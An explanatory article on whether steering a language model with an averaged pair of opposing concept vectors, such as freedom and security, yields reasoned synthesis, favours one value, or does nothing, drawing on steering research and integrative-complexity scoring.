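# Does steering with a blended concept vector join opposing values or favour one of them?

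## What is a blended concept vector, and what is disputed about it?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector, a long list of numbers, to the model's internal activations while it generates text. The model's weights and prompt stay the same. Researchers usually build each vector for a single concept, such as love or honesty. This is called a concept vector, and a blended vector is the average of two of them. The dispute is about blends of concepts that conflict, such as freedom and security. A model steered with such a blend might write text that explains when each value should give way, it might favour one of them, or the blend might have no effect that anyone would call reasoning about a tradeoff.

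### How an added vector changes the output

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. That vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In GPT-2-XL, released in 2019, the residual stream has 1,600 numbers at each position.

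Every layer works by adding to the same stream, so an experimenter can add a vector to it too. The usual hypothesis for why this could have a sensible effect is that models represent many features of a text as directions in activation space. Adding a vector in the right direction would then make one kind of continuation more probable and leave the rest of the computation usable.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) give the standard historical example in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They padded the single-word prompts "Love" and "Hate" to the same number of tokens, ran the model on each, and recorded the residual stream just before a chosen layer. They then subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations to get a vector, and multiplied it by a number called the steering strength. While the model processed a new prompt, they added the result to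 the residual stream at the same layer and let the remaining layers run as usual. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

Turner and colleagues generated three completions for each demonstration of this sort and printed the most compelling one, so the example shows what steering can do but not how often it does it. Their measured results were more modest. When Llama 3 continued negative film reviews, 67% of the continuations were positive with steering and 42% without. Steering also made the text less fluent. The text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it is under another language model, rose from about 6 to 15.

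Researchers now build vectors from many more examples. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference over many pairs of texts and added the result at every token position after the user's prompt. Any single pair differs in more ways than the intended one, and the accidental differences tend to cancel over a large set. Software has made this routine. With the toolkit that Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025), in *Dialz*, describe, a user supplies two phrases such as "filled with love" and "filled with hate". The program puts each phrase behind an instruction to act that way, combines it with a set of sentences (100 to 500 is common), and records the activations, typically at the last token. One of its two methods is then a plain average of differences:

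v = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here n is the number of pairs, and hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations for the two members of pair i at one layer. The toolkit's default method takes the direction along which the differences are largest overall, which will often be similar. Sample sizes in research are of the same order. For example, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses 250 samples per vector by default.

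Researchers must choose what to subtract when they build a concept vector. A pole-versus-pole vector, such as "Love" minus "Hate", contrasts one opposing concept, or pole, directly with the other. A pole-versus-neutral vector contrasts one pole with text that has no particular bearing on either. In *Creative Collision*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) built two pole-versus-neutral vectors, one from 100 passages from Steven Spielberg's films and one from 100 passages from Martin Scorsese's. They averaged the activations over each set, subtracted the average for 100 neutral narrative passages, and scaled both vectors to length one so that neither would be larger than the other in a mixture. During generation, they added the mixture at every token position in 19 of the model's 40 layers.

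Some subtraction seems necessary in either case. Activations are not centred on zero, so the average for any set of texts contains a large part that all texts share, and subtracting removes it. *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives this explanation, but its author had not yet tested it systematically.

### Blending freedom and security

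To blend freedom and security, an experimenter would collect texts that argue from freedom, texts that argue from security, and neutral texts. Subtracting the neutral average from each of the other two gives v_F and v_S. The neutral texts matter here. Had the experimenter used freedom minus security for one vector and security minus freedom for the other, the two would add up to exactly zero. The blend changes the residual stream h at a chosen layer and token position to

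h + λ(v_F + v_S)/2

where λ is the steering strength. This is the same as adding both vectors at once, each at half strength. Whatever the two vectors share survives the averaging, and whatever separates them cancels. Unequal blends are possible too: Sahoo and Shenk give one vector the weight α and the other 1 − α, so that the equal blend is the case α = ½.

Adding a second vector does not always help, even when the two vectors agree. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports a test of two vectors for the same concept, one built from text generation and one from image generation. The text vector alone scored 0.76 for expressing the concept, while the equal average of the two scored 0.73. This is only weak evidence about opposing values, because their vectors may not agree.

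The blended vector is the same whatever the prompt. Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, see this as a general weakness, because using a fixed vector presupposes that the same direction strengthens a concept in every context. The difficulty is sharper for a tradeoff. An answer that relates freedom to security has to say when one gives way to the other, and a fixed sum of two directions doesn't specify that condition. If such a condition appears in the output, the layers after the point of addition must have supplied it, drawing on the prompt and on what the model learned in training.

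Those layers might well do so, because they are not linear and an averaged input need not produce an averaged output. Turner and colleagues hoped for something similar from steering. They imagined a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians, which no prompt could get to write eloquent mathematics because its training data contained none. They suggested that steering might activate the two capacities together. But eloquence and mathematics do not compete, since a paragraph can have plenty of both, whereas a government cannot read a message and also leave it private. Turner and colleagues also note that they had not examined how their method affects reasoning, which is where a model would have to work out such a tradeoff.

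### What a blend might do

The table illustrates the possibilities with sample answers to one test prompt, "May a state read private messages to prevent attacks?" Interpreting a steered answer requires comparing it with the baseline output, which is what the same model writes for the same prompt without steering. In this example, the baseline output is "Laws differ. Many countries allow some interception, and critics warn of abuse." Both the baseline output and the sample answers are invented.

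| Outcome | What it means | Invented sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | The text relates the poles, for example by a condition or a ranking | "Only with a judge's warrant against a named suspect. Without specific grounds, privacy comes first." |
| Juxtaposition | The text mentions both poles and leaves them unrelated | "Privacy is vital to a free society. Preventing attacks is vital too." |
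| Pole shift | The text moves from the baseline toward one pole at the other's expense | "Yes. Saving lives comes first, and honest people lose little." |
| Generic shift | The expression of both poles rises, or both fall | "Laws differ. Many countries allow some interception to keep the public safe, and critics warn of abuse and lost liberty." |
| No change | The text matches the baseline in every respect that matters | "Laws vary. Interception is legal in many countries, though critics fear abuse." |
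| Incoherent text | The steering has damaged the language itself | "The state the free secure may messages of the prevent the prevent" |

Of these outcomes, synthesis and juxtaposition describe a single text, while a pole shift or a generic shift is a difference between two texts. An answer can therefore belong in two rows. If the baseline mentioned neither value and the blend produced a sentence on each, the result is both a generic shift and a juxtaposition. Distinguishing synthesis from juxtaposition requires separate criteria, because a single "however" can make two unrelated sentences look connected.

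Asking whether a blend joins opposing values or favours one of them is too narrow, because it covers only synthesis and pole shift and omits other realistic outcomes, such as a generic shift. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to an equal blend as a comparison for their own method. They pooled sentences from both poles of a concept, such as left-leaning and right-leaning politics, averaged the activations, and subtracted the average for random sentences. With equal numbers of sentences from each pole, this is algebraically the same as (v_F + v_S)/2. Their stated aim was a generic shift, toward the concept and away from neither pole.

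They got very little of the effect they wanted. A classifier compared steered and unsteered answers on 500 prompts not used for tuning. For political leaning, the steered answer scored higher on 50% of prompts with the smaller of two models and 48% with the larger, which is about chance. For sentiment, it scored higher on 56% with both models. In 30% of the settings they tried, the average output was more than twice its normal length, which they took as a sign of repetitive and incoherent text. This is only indirect evidence about freedom and security, because the scores do not show whether any answer related the two poles. It does make it plausible that an equal blend would change nothing or produce incoherent text.

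A method that treats both poles alike can still produce a pole shift, especially when the model already leans toward one pole. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues proposed the conceptor, a matrix that preserves the directions in which its training texts vary most and damps the others. They trained it on pooled texts from both political poles. On multiple-choice questions about politics, the model chose the left-leaning option 70% of the time without steering and 84% with the conceptor. A conceptor multiplies activations, whereas a blended vector is added to them, so this result does not carry over directly to blended vectors.

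The effect of a blend also depends on steering strength, since the same blend may leave the text unchanged at a low setting and ruin it at a high one. In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, equal blends at high strength produced run-on text, with a reported average of some 280 to 305 tokens per sentence. That figure cannot be right as it stands, because they capped each passage at 200 tokens, but the direction of the effect is plausible. Li and colleagues observe that steering that helps on average can still backfire on a fair share of inputs, and that it becomes less reliable in long texts and when several attributes are involved. Both conditions apply to a blend meant to produce a reasoned answer on surveillance.

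Sahoo and Shenk also show that one set of outputs can be read in opposite ways. A classifier trained to tell the two directors apart assigned the equal blends to Spielberg with near certainty, which they describe as dominance. Yet with a quarter of the weight on Scorsese, a classifier of moral tone found both positive and negative moral language in the text, and they call the mixture "generative, not merely interpolative". Both measures are weak evidence. The first classifier gave even text steered purely toward Scorsese about a 50% chance of being Spielberg, so it may be biased toward Spielberg whatever the text. The second detects both kinds of moral language but doesn't check whether the passage relates them, so text that merely puts them side by side would also pass.

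### Why the answer matters

A developer may want balanced answers to contested questions without writing an instruction for every case. A blended vector looks attractive for this because it requires no retraining, takes up no room in the prompt, and can be adjusted in strength. If blends produce synthesis, the developer has an easy way to get balanced answers. If they produce juxtaposition, a sentence in the prompt asking for both sides would probably work as well. A pole shift would be the worst result, because the developer would be releasing a biased model as a balanced one and could not detect the bias from the formula.

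Some researchers will want to use a blend to study how a model represents a tradeoff between freedom and security. Conditional answers under both vectors don't by themselves show that the model encodes the two values separately and weighs them in its later layers. The part that v_F and v_S share may be something as broad as political argument, and a model pushed toward political argument may write about warrants and judges without weighing two separate quantities. It may also write about them with no steering at all. A blend that changes nothing is just as ambiguous, because the two vectors may never have captured the values they were named after. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would need at least the baseline output, the output under each vector alone, and the output under an unrelated vector of the same length as the blend.

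## What is left when two opposing vectors are averaged?

The result depends on how the experimenter built the vectors. Two pole-versus-pole vectors cancel completely, so a model steered with their average produces its baseline output. Two pole-versus-neutral vectors usually don't cancel completely. Let m_F, m_S and m_0 be the average activations over the freedom, security and neutral texts, so that v_F = m_F − m_0 and v_S = m_S − m_0. The average of v_F and v_S is zero only if m_0 is exactly midway between m_F and m_S.

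### The shared and specific components

A sum and a difference are enough to describe any pair of vectors:

v_F = s + d and v_S = s − d

The two vectors are v_F = s + d and v_S = s − d, where s = (v_F + v_S)/2 is their shared component and d = (v_F − v_S)/2 is the specific component. Averaging them cancels d and leaves s.

If an activation space had only two axes, one for political argument and one running from security to freedom, v_F might be (3, 1) and v_S might be (3, −1). Their average would be (3, 0), which steers toward political argument as strongly as either original vector but has no component on the security–freedom axis.

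The choice of neutral text matters more for a blend than for a comparison of the poles. Putting the averages back into the definitions gives

s = (m_F + m_S)/2 − m_0 and d = (m_F − m_S)/2

The neutral average cancels out of d but not s, which is the vector from the neutral average to the midpoint of the poles. If the neutral texts are recipes, s will include politics, argument and probably formal English. If they are dry accounts of parliamentary procedure, s will contain much less of the politics, and what remains may be closer to advocacy. Two experimenters could therefore both report averaging freedom and security but have added quite different vectors.

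Without subtraction, the blend consists largely of the offset that all activations share. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, averaged GPT-2-XL's activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then listed the five vocabulary items that best matched each average. The three lists were identical: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the average for a sample of ordinary training text, fantasy gave words such as "enchanted" and "magical", and sports gave "victorious" and "triumph". A blend of the unsubtracted fantasy and sports vectors would therefore resemble both very closely, but because of the shared offset rather than anything about the genres. It would probably also steer badly. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues left out the subtraction from their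 pooled average of both poles, 58% of settings produced overlong, degenerate text, almost twice the share with subtraction.

Opposing poles seem to share a good deal. For each pole of a concept, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues took the ten directions that carried most of the activations. They then computed the mean squared cosine between the two sets, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets at right angles. The poles of a single concept overlapped at roughly 0.50 to 0.67, whereas sentiment and political leaning, two separate concepts, overlapped at about 0.19. They appear not to have subtracted an offset from the activations, which would inflate the figures both within and between concepts. The greater overlap within a concept is unsurprising, since people who argue for and against a tax both write about the tax.

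The specific component, d, can also have a strong effect. A pole-versus-pole vector equals 2d, and in the same work a vector for positive minus negative sentiment strengthened the relevant pole on 64% of positive prompts but only 16% of negative ones. Reversing the vector gave 21% and 72%. The vector therefore shifts sentiment towards either pole depending on its sign, and this effect cancels in an equal blend. The near-chance scores for the equal blend in that work are consistent with this, although they don't show whether s was ineffective in itself or only poorly estimated.

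### The length and direction of an equal blend

How much survives the averaging depends on the angle between the parents. The cosine c of that angle is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If both parents have length one, the squared length of the blend is

|s|² = (v_F + v_S)·(v_F + v_S)/4 = (1 + 1 + 2c)/4 = (1 + c)/2

so its length is √((1 + c)/2). To get its cosine with a parent, take the inner product s·v_F, which is also (1 + c)/2, and divide by the length of s. The result is √((1 + c)/2) again, and by symmetry the same holds for v_S. The specific component has length √((1 − c)/2).

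| Cosine between the parents, c | Length of the blend, and its cosine with each parent | Length of the specific component |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 (no direction, so no cosine) | 1.00 |
| −0.45 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

At c = 0.87, the blend is nearly the same as either parent. If the steered model then writes about both freedom and security, the experimenter should suspect that v_F alone would have had the same effect. At c = 0.29, the parents are 73 degrees apart and the blend is 37 degrees from each, so it is a distinct intervention. Its cosine of 0.80 with both parents is still no evidence that it has joined the two values, because that figure follows from the formula, which gives 0.71 even for unrelated, orthogonal vectors.

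The sign of the cosine also doesn't show whether two concepts conflict. *ORBIT* (2026), which proposes a method for steering several attributes at once, reports a cosine of 0.46 between vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone, but −0.45 between vectors for a concise and an expert one, even though an expert can be concise. Freedom and security can conflict, yet their vectors could easily have a positive cosine, because the texts behind both are about government and rights and the neutral texts may not be.

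When the freedom and security vectors, v_F and v_S, have equal length, their average s = (v_F + v_S)/2 is at right angles to half their difference, d = (v_F − v_S)/2, because s·d = (|v_F|² − |v_S|²)/4. Adding s would therefore not change the output of a linear classifier that reads along d, the axis between security and freedom, at the layer of the intervention. If the model's output still leaned toward one value, that lean would have to arise in later layers.

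### When one vector is longer

If the two vectors have unequal lengths, their average favours the longer one. Take two vectors at right angles, with length 3 for freedom and 1 for security. Their average is (1.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.95 with the freedom vector and 0.32 with the security vector. Its cosine with the freedom-minus-security direction is 0.80. Giving the two vectors equal weights would in effect steer toward freedom.

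For lengths a and b the cosine of the blend with the first parent is

(a + bc)/√(a² + b² + 2abc)

and exchanging a and b gives the other. When c is negative, the blend can even point away from the shorter parent. With lengths 3 and 1 and ORBIT's cosine of −0.45, the two values are 0.94 and −0.13. The blend would then slightly oppose one of the two concepts named in its label.

*ORBIT* reports that vector lengths vary substantially between traits, and that the trait with the longest vector changes with depth. A blend added at many layers at once may therefore lean toward freedom at some layers and toward security at others. Scaling every vector to length one before mixing, as Sahoo and Shenk did with their film-director vectors, removes this problem. It may also help keep the text coherent. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) finds that, as the number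 of traits grows, methods using unit-length vectors produce much more coherent text than other methods. Trait expression still fell under every method as traits were added, and with four traits, steering by most methods either failed to increase it or reduced it.

Vectors of equal length do not necessarily have equal influence, however. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the separation between the positive and negative activations accounted for only 0.2% of the variance in how strongly the steered text expressed the trait. In a case study on Llama-3.1-8B, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found a clear ranking among five moral values in how much the output changed per unit of steering. If freedom responds twice as strongly as security, a blend of their unit vectors will favour freedom. Matching the two vectors on their measured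 effects is probably a better way to make a blend equal than matching them on length, though it takes more work.

### Rescaling a short blend

Averaging also weakens the intervention. At steering strength λ, a single unit vector moves the residual stream by λ, while the blend moves it by 0.80λ when c = 0.29 and by 0.52λ when c = −0.45. An experimenter who uses the same λ for single vectors and blends may therefore see no effect from the blend and attribute this to the conflict between the values, when the cause was the smaller shift.

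Scaling the blend back to length one restores its overall strength but does not change its direction. For c = 0.29, the push along each parent rises from 0.65λ to 0.80λ, still short of λ, and none of the specific component comes back. Pushing along both parents as hard as each single vector does requires multiplying the unscaled blend by 2/(1 + c), which is 1.6 for c = 0.29 but 20 for c = −0.9. Such large factors are risky because each parent is estimated from perhaps a hundred texts. When the parents nearly cancel, a large part of the remainder may be sampling error, which rescaling also amplifies.

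Rescaling also changes both the direction and the length (norm) of the activation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates these two effects. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the added vector is at right angles to it. If the added vector also has length 10, the resulting activation has a cosine of 0.71 with that vector and is 41% longer than before. The unscaled blend for c = 0.29 has length 8 at the same strength, so adding it gives a cosine of 0.63 and a 28% increase in length. The usual strength setting changes direction and length together, and its effect varies between tokens because their activations differ in length.

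Aparin and Gaintseva worked with seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They first trained linear classifiers to detect each concept. Classifiers given only the direction of an activation did about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only the norm were close to chance. They then steered activations to a fixed cosine with the concept vector and varied only the norm. At a cosine of 0.7, raising the norm 20% above its original value reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while concept scores moved by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. So the concept was encoded in the activation's direction, and changing the norm mainly affected fluency. They suggest that strong steering at a fixed norm harms fluency because it leaves less room for the other information the activation has to carry.

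This evidence bears on blends only indirectly, because the norm is that of the steered activation, the experiments steered with one vector at a time at a single layer, and sentiment is simpler than a tradeoff. But it suggests comparing a blend with its parents by matching the final cosine of the activations and reporting the norm separately. If the proposed explanation is right, strong steering is also a poor way to look for synthesis, because it suppresses the details of the prompt that an answer on surveillance would have to use.

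### Vectors from texts that weigh both values

Any blend of v_F and v_S lies in the plane they span, whatever its scale. An experimenter could instead collect texts that weigh freedom against security, such as court opinions on wiretapping, and subtract the average activation for neutral texts from the average for these texts. The resulting vector could lie outside that plane. If the model has a direction for weighing one consideration against another, one-sided texts may barely activate it, and then no blend of v_F and v_S would contain much of it.

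Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared single and joint vectors for personality traits in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*. They had three small models play fictional characters and scored each character on eight traits from Carl Jung's psychology, such as introverted thinking and extroverted feeling. They built the vector for a single trait by subtracting the average activation of the ten lowest-scoring characters from that of the ten highest. For a pair of traits, they ranked the characters by the sum of both scores and built a joint vector in the same way. They then found the weighted mixture of the two single vectors closest to the joint vector, which had length one, and measured what was left over.

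The remainder, the part of the joint vector that the best mixture of its two trait vectors misses, averaged 0.38, 0.35 and 0.19 in the three models. Rebuilding the joint vector from two unrelated traits left 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38, and for a random vector the remainder was 1.00. A remainder of 0.38 means a cosine of about 0.92 between the joint vector and its best mixture, so mixtures capture most but not all of the joint direction. Thinking and feeling are the closest to opposing poles in this set, since their vectors point away from each other. The pair of introverted thinking and extroverted feeling left remainders of 0.38, 0.36 and 0.19, close to the averages for all pairs.

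These figures probably overstate how closely an equal blend matches the joint vector, because the best weights were often far from equal, for example 0.93 and 0.25 for introverted thinking and extroverted intuition in Llama-3.1-8B. On the other hand, with ten characters in each group, some of the remainder must be noise. Zai and colleagues also did not test whether the mixture steers a model as the joint vector does. More importantly for opposing values, a character who scores high on two traits has both but does not necessarily relate them to each other. A vector built from court opinions that relate opposing values might lie considerably further from the plane.

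### What a linear response predicts

The later layers might still supply the weighing themselves, and there is a way to test for this. The blended activation h + λs is exactly halfway between h + λv_F and h + λv_S, the activations under each vector alone. If some score of the output responds linearly to the activation, the score under the blend must also be halfway between the two. Writing Δ for the change from the baseline output:

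Δ_blend = (Δ_F + Δ_S)/2

Any departure from this must come from nonlinear processing after the vector is added. For small vectors, linearity is a reasonable starting assumption. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) approximates the effect of adding a vector v on the logits, the scores that the model turns into token probabilities, as λJ(x)v, where the matrix J(x) describes how sensitive the logits for prompt x are to each direction at that layer. This first-order approximation is linear in v and leaves out the nonlinear effects of attention and other later steps.

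Suppose the prompt is again "May a state read private messages to prevent attacks?" and the score is the log-odds of "yes" over "no". If v_F lowers the score by 2 and v_S raises it by 1, a linear response predicts that the blend lowers it by 0.5. That result would be a mild pole shift toward freedom, and the unequal strength of the two vectors would be enough to explain it. The same calculation applies to a score for synthesis. If 20% of baseline answers state a condition under which one value gives way, compared with 30% under v_F and 26% under v_S, the linear prediction for the blend is about 28%. That is more synthesis than the baseline, even with no interaction between the values. A result of 60% would be much more interesting because it is far above the linear prediction.

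Whether two vectors appear to interact can depend on whether the score is a percentage or log-odds. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) steered models toward personas such as a narcissist and recorded how often the model agreed with statements that fit. Steering shifted the log-odds of such an answer roughly in proportion to its strength, so the probability followed an S-shaped curve. If the baseline probability is 50%, and one vector raises the log-odds by 4 while another does nothing, the single results are 98% and 50%, which average to 74%. A blend with a linear effect raises the log-odds by 2, which gives 88%. Someone who ran the test on percentages would therefore report a 14-point interaction, even though the blend's effect on the log-odds is exactly the average of the two single effects.

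Bigelow and colleagues found that the response was approximately linear for strengths between −1 and 1 on their scale and tapered off beyond that. In the case study of moral values in Llama-3.1-8B, straight lines also fit well, accounting for at least 90% of the variance in the response for each of the five values. Neither result tests two opposed values together. Bigelow and colleagues combined a single vector with examples in the prompt, and they fitted their model to averages over many prompts. Averages hide the inputs on which steering backfires, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* counts separately as "anti-steerable". The comparison should therefore use the same prompts in every condition and examine the results for each prompt.

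A departure from the prediction does not by itself show synthesis. A single vector's effect may not scale linearly with its strength, which would produce a gap even if the two vectors never interacted. Running each vector alone at half strength helps test for this, because the blend is the sum of the two half-strength vectors. If the blend's effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, the vectors interact on that measure. But the interaction may just be the model breaking down. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), 40 of 171 pairs of traits combined at maximum strength were "destructive", with both traits suppressed. Long answers are also harder to interpret because each sampled token changes the context for the next, so small differences in the first sentence can grow into different arguments.

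If the blend instead matches the prediction on the log-odds of "yes", this shows only that averaging is enough to explain that score. The test misses any difference the score doesn't measure. For example, two answers can be equally likely to say "yes" while only one explains when the state must stop.

### Reading a blended vector

To find which concept a blend is closest to, the method that takes the least compute is to project it onto the vocabulary, by taking its inner product with the output vector of every token and listing the tokens that score highest. Jorgensen and colleagues obtained their lists of genre words this way. Projection is linear, so a token's score for the blend is the average of its scores for the two original vectors. The top of the list will therefore tend to hold words that score high for both. For freedom and security, these might be "constitutional" or "lawful",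 while "liberty" would rank lower if it scored poorly for security, and "threat" if it scored poorly for freedom.

This method ignores all the layers between the intervention and the output, so it works best near the end of the network. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, and identified the token whose probability a last-layer vector raised most at the start of the answer. Putting that token in front of the answer, without steering, reproduced a substantial part of the gain in accuracy. A blend added halfway through a network can affect the output in many more ways, and a list of words may miss most of them.

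Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers label these directions, called features, by looking at the texts that activate them. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists selecting such features as one of five standard ways to build a steering vector, and the same dictionary can also be used to interpret a vector. Feeding the blend directly into the autoencoder is questionable because the autoencoder learned from whole activations and the blend is a difference between averages. It seems safer to encode ordinary activations with and without the blend added and see which features change.

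The experimenter can also compare the blend with other concept vectors, such as "law", "compromise" or "political argument", built at the same layer with the same neutral texts. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, random vectors typically have cosines of about 0.025 in size. A cosine of 0.3 is far above that but accounts for only 9% of the blend's squared length. In the experiments by Zai and colleagues, mixtures of unrelated traits rebuilt part of every joint vector, which means that trait vectors have something in common regardless of their content. A fair benchmark is therefore the blend's typical cosine with unrelated concepts, rather than with random vectors. If the vectors for freedom and security have a cosine of 0.29 with each other, another concept's cosine with the blend must exceed 0.80 for it to be nearer to the blend than they are.

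Even a very near neighbour of the averaged vector may not predict the output. The first-order effect of steering with v is J(x)v, and the output can be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.97 to "compromise" still has a remainder of length 0.24, which will dominate if the output is ten times as sensitive to it. Conversely, two vectors that are far apart have the same first-order effect if they differ only in directions to which the output is insensitive. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes a related point about the features that tools like sparse autoencoders extract. Two features may overlap in direction and still never interfere, because no text activates both.

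The effect also depends on the prompt, since J depends on x. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) tests a direction for whether a model judges an answer to be correct. The direction was fitted on prompts that ask for "Yes" or "No" and added three-quarters of the way through the network. On prompts of that kind, adding one unit raised the logit for "correct" relative to "incorrect" by 2.39. The increase was 1.30 on prompts where the letters A and B stood for the two verdicts, and 0.46 when the letters were swapped. The vector, the layer, the question and the vector's cosine with anything in a catalogue were the same in all three cases.

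## What would count as a synthesis of two opposing values?

An experimenter cannot tell from a blended vector's geometry what the steered model will write, and so has to look for synthesis in the text. Political psychologists similarly score speeches and letters for "integrative complexity" to tell whether a politician was weighing competing considerations.

### Scoring a text for integrative complexity

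*Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) defines the two parts of the score, differentiation and integration. A passage shows differentiation when it recognises at least two perspectives on an issue, or two dimensions of it, as legitimate. It shows integration when it connects them, for example through a tradeoff, a synthesis that combines them, or a wider framework in which each has a place. Coders score the structure of the reasoning and ignore its conclusion, so passages for and against surveillance can get the same score.

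The scale runs from 1 to 7. A passage scores 2, 4 or 6 when the features of the next level are only implicit. The table gives invented answers to the prompt "May a state read private messages to prevent attacks?"

| Score | What the passage must show | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither differentiation nor integration | "Yes. A state that lets an attack happen has failed, and honest people lose nothing when an officer reads their messages." |
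| 3 | Differentiation only | "Intercepted messages help the police stop attacks, and saving lives is a duty of the state. Private conversation matters as well, because people need somewhere to think aloud." |
| 5 | Differentiation and some integration | "More interception prevents some attacks and costs some privacy. Police should read a suspect's messages if a judge has seen evidence of a plot. Otherwise privacy should win." |
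| 7 | A general principle that explains how the considerations interact | "The more easily courts can correct a power, the less evidence it should need. A suspect can challenge a warrant, so moderate evidence of a plot will do. Nobody can challenge the secret reading of everyone's messages, so even a serious threat doesn't justify it." |

The answer scoring 3 is a juxtaposition, and those scoring 5 and 7 are syntheses. A score of 5 is therefore a reasonable threshold.

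Counting words would not identify a synthesis. Phrases such as "on the other hand" and "nevertheless" often accompany differentiation, but under the scoring manual they are neither necessary nor sufficient for any score. Coders qualify by reaching a correlation of at least 0.85 with an expert's scores, which has usually taken a several-day workshop.

Researchers normally average the scores of at least five paragraphs per person and occasion. For steered text, this average could hide how many answers contain a synthesis. Five answers that each score 3 contain none, while five answers scoring 1, 1, 1, 5 and 7 contain two, yet both sets have a mean of 3. The share of answers that score 5 or more is a better summary.

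The prompt may also need changing. Suedfeld and colleagues warn that coders cannot score purely descriptive accounts, and a model can answer a question that begins "May a state" by reporting what various laws allow. "Should a state be allowed to" is probably safer. The steered output can be compared with the baseline only if coders can score both.

A text can also score 5 without dealing with the conflict. Suedfeld and colleagues illustrate this score with a passage whose writer promises that action against global warming will bring both jobs and a cleaner environment. The writer connects the two goals by denying that they compete. A similar answer about surveillance would be that strong encryption protects people from criminals and officials alike, so privacy and security rise together. This may well be true, but it doesn't help a judge decide whether the police may open a suspect's phone.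 An experimenter who cares about tradeoffs should require both a 5 and some indication of what to do when the two values cannot both be satisfied.

### When people reason in this way

According to Philip Tetlock's value pluralism model, people reason in complex ways when two values conflict and they consider both important, and about equally so. Someone who values privacy far more than security can choose privacy without such complex reasoning.

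The model grew out of a pattern among politicians. Tetlock (1984) scored confidential interviews with 89 members of the British House of Commons. Moderate socialists scored highest, followed by moderate conservatives, and extremists on both sides scored lowest. He argued that politicians moderately left of centre want both equality and individual freedom, which often conflict, while those further to either side tend to put one of them first.

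A 1986 laboratory study by Tetlock, which Suedfeld and colleagues summarise, bears on whether moderate socialists are simply more complex thinkers. It found that the issue people reasoned about most complexly depended on which values they ranked highly in a standard survey. Moderate liberals who ranked both equality and their own prosperity highly reasoned most complexly about paying higher taxes to help the poor. Moderate conservatives, who ranked national defence and their own prosperity highly, reasoned most complexly about higher taxes for defence. A general difference between liberals and conservatives would not explain this pattern.

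Suedfeld and colleagues do not mention a conflict between freedom and national security among the issues in that study. The closest one they describe is between defence and prosperity, so applying the model to surveillance is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

Other studies broadly support the model. Koo and Min (2001), in *Integrative Complexity of Reasoning*, predicted the complexity of people's reasoning about policy from how similarly they ranked the two conflicting values, how highly they ranked them on average, and the interaction between these two measures. All the predictions held, and political orientation added little once the analysis included the value conflict. This test, from Seoul, is useful as independent evidence. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010) acknowledges that its author and his students, notably Tetlock, produced most of the early studies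 of integrative complexity. In another experiment that Suedfeld and colleagues report, students wrote more complex essays about the environment and economic growth than about economic growth and the preservation of human life, a pair they saw as conflicting less.

The two main doubts about what causes the complexity concern people's roles and the context of the issue. Canadian members of parliament gave more complex speeches when their party governed than members of the opposition did, and Koo and Min found that people reasoned more complexly in a role with high accountability. Liberal parties held power for much of the period in the countries studied, so part of the difference between left and right may come from holding office. Tetlock, Peterson and Lerner (1996), in *Revising the value pluralism model of ideological reasoning*, added assumptions about social content and context, and Myyry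 (2002), in *Everyday value conflicts and integrative complexity of thought*, studied how an issue's context affects complexity outside politics.

The other doubt is about the direction of causation. Kristiansen and Zanna (1994), in *The Rhetorical Use of Values to Justify Social and Intergroup Attitudes*, argue that an attitude, once formed, can bias which values seem relevant to a person and how complex their reasoning is. Someone might favour surveillance first and only then come to see security as important. Similarly, a language model could begin its answer with "Yes" and continue with whatever text usually follows.

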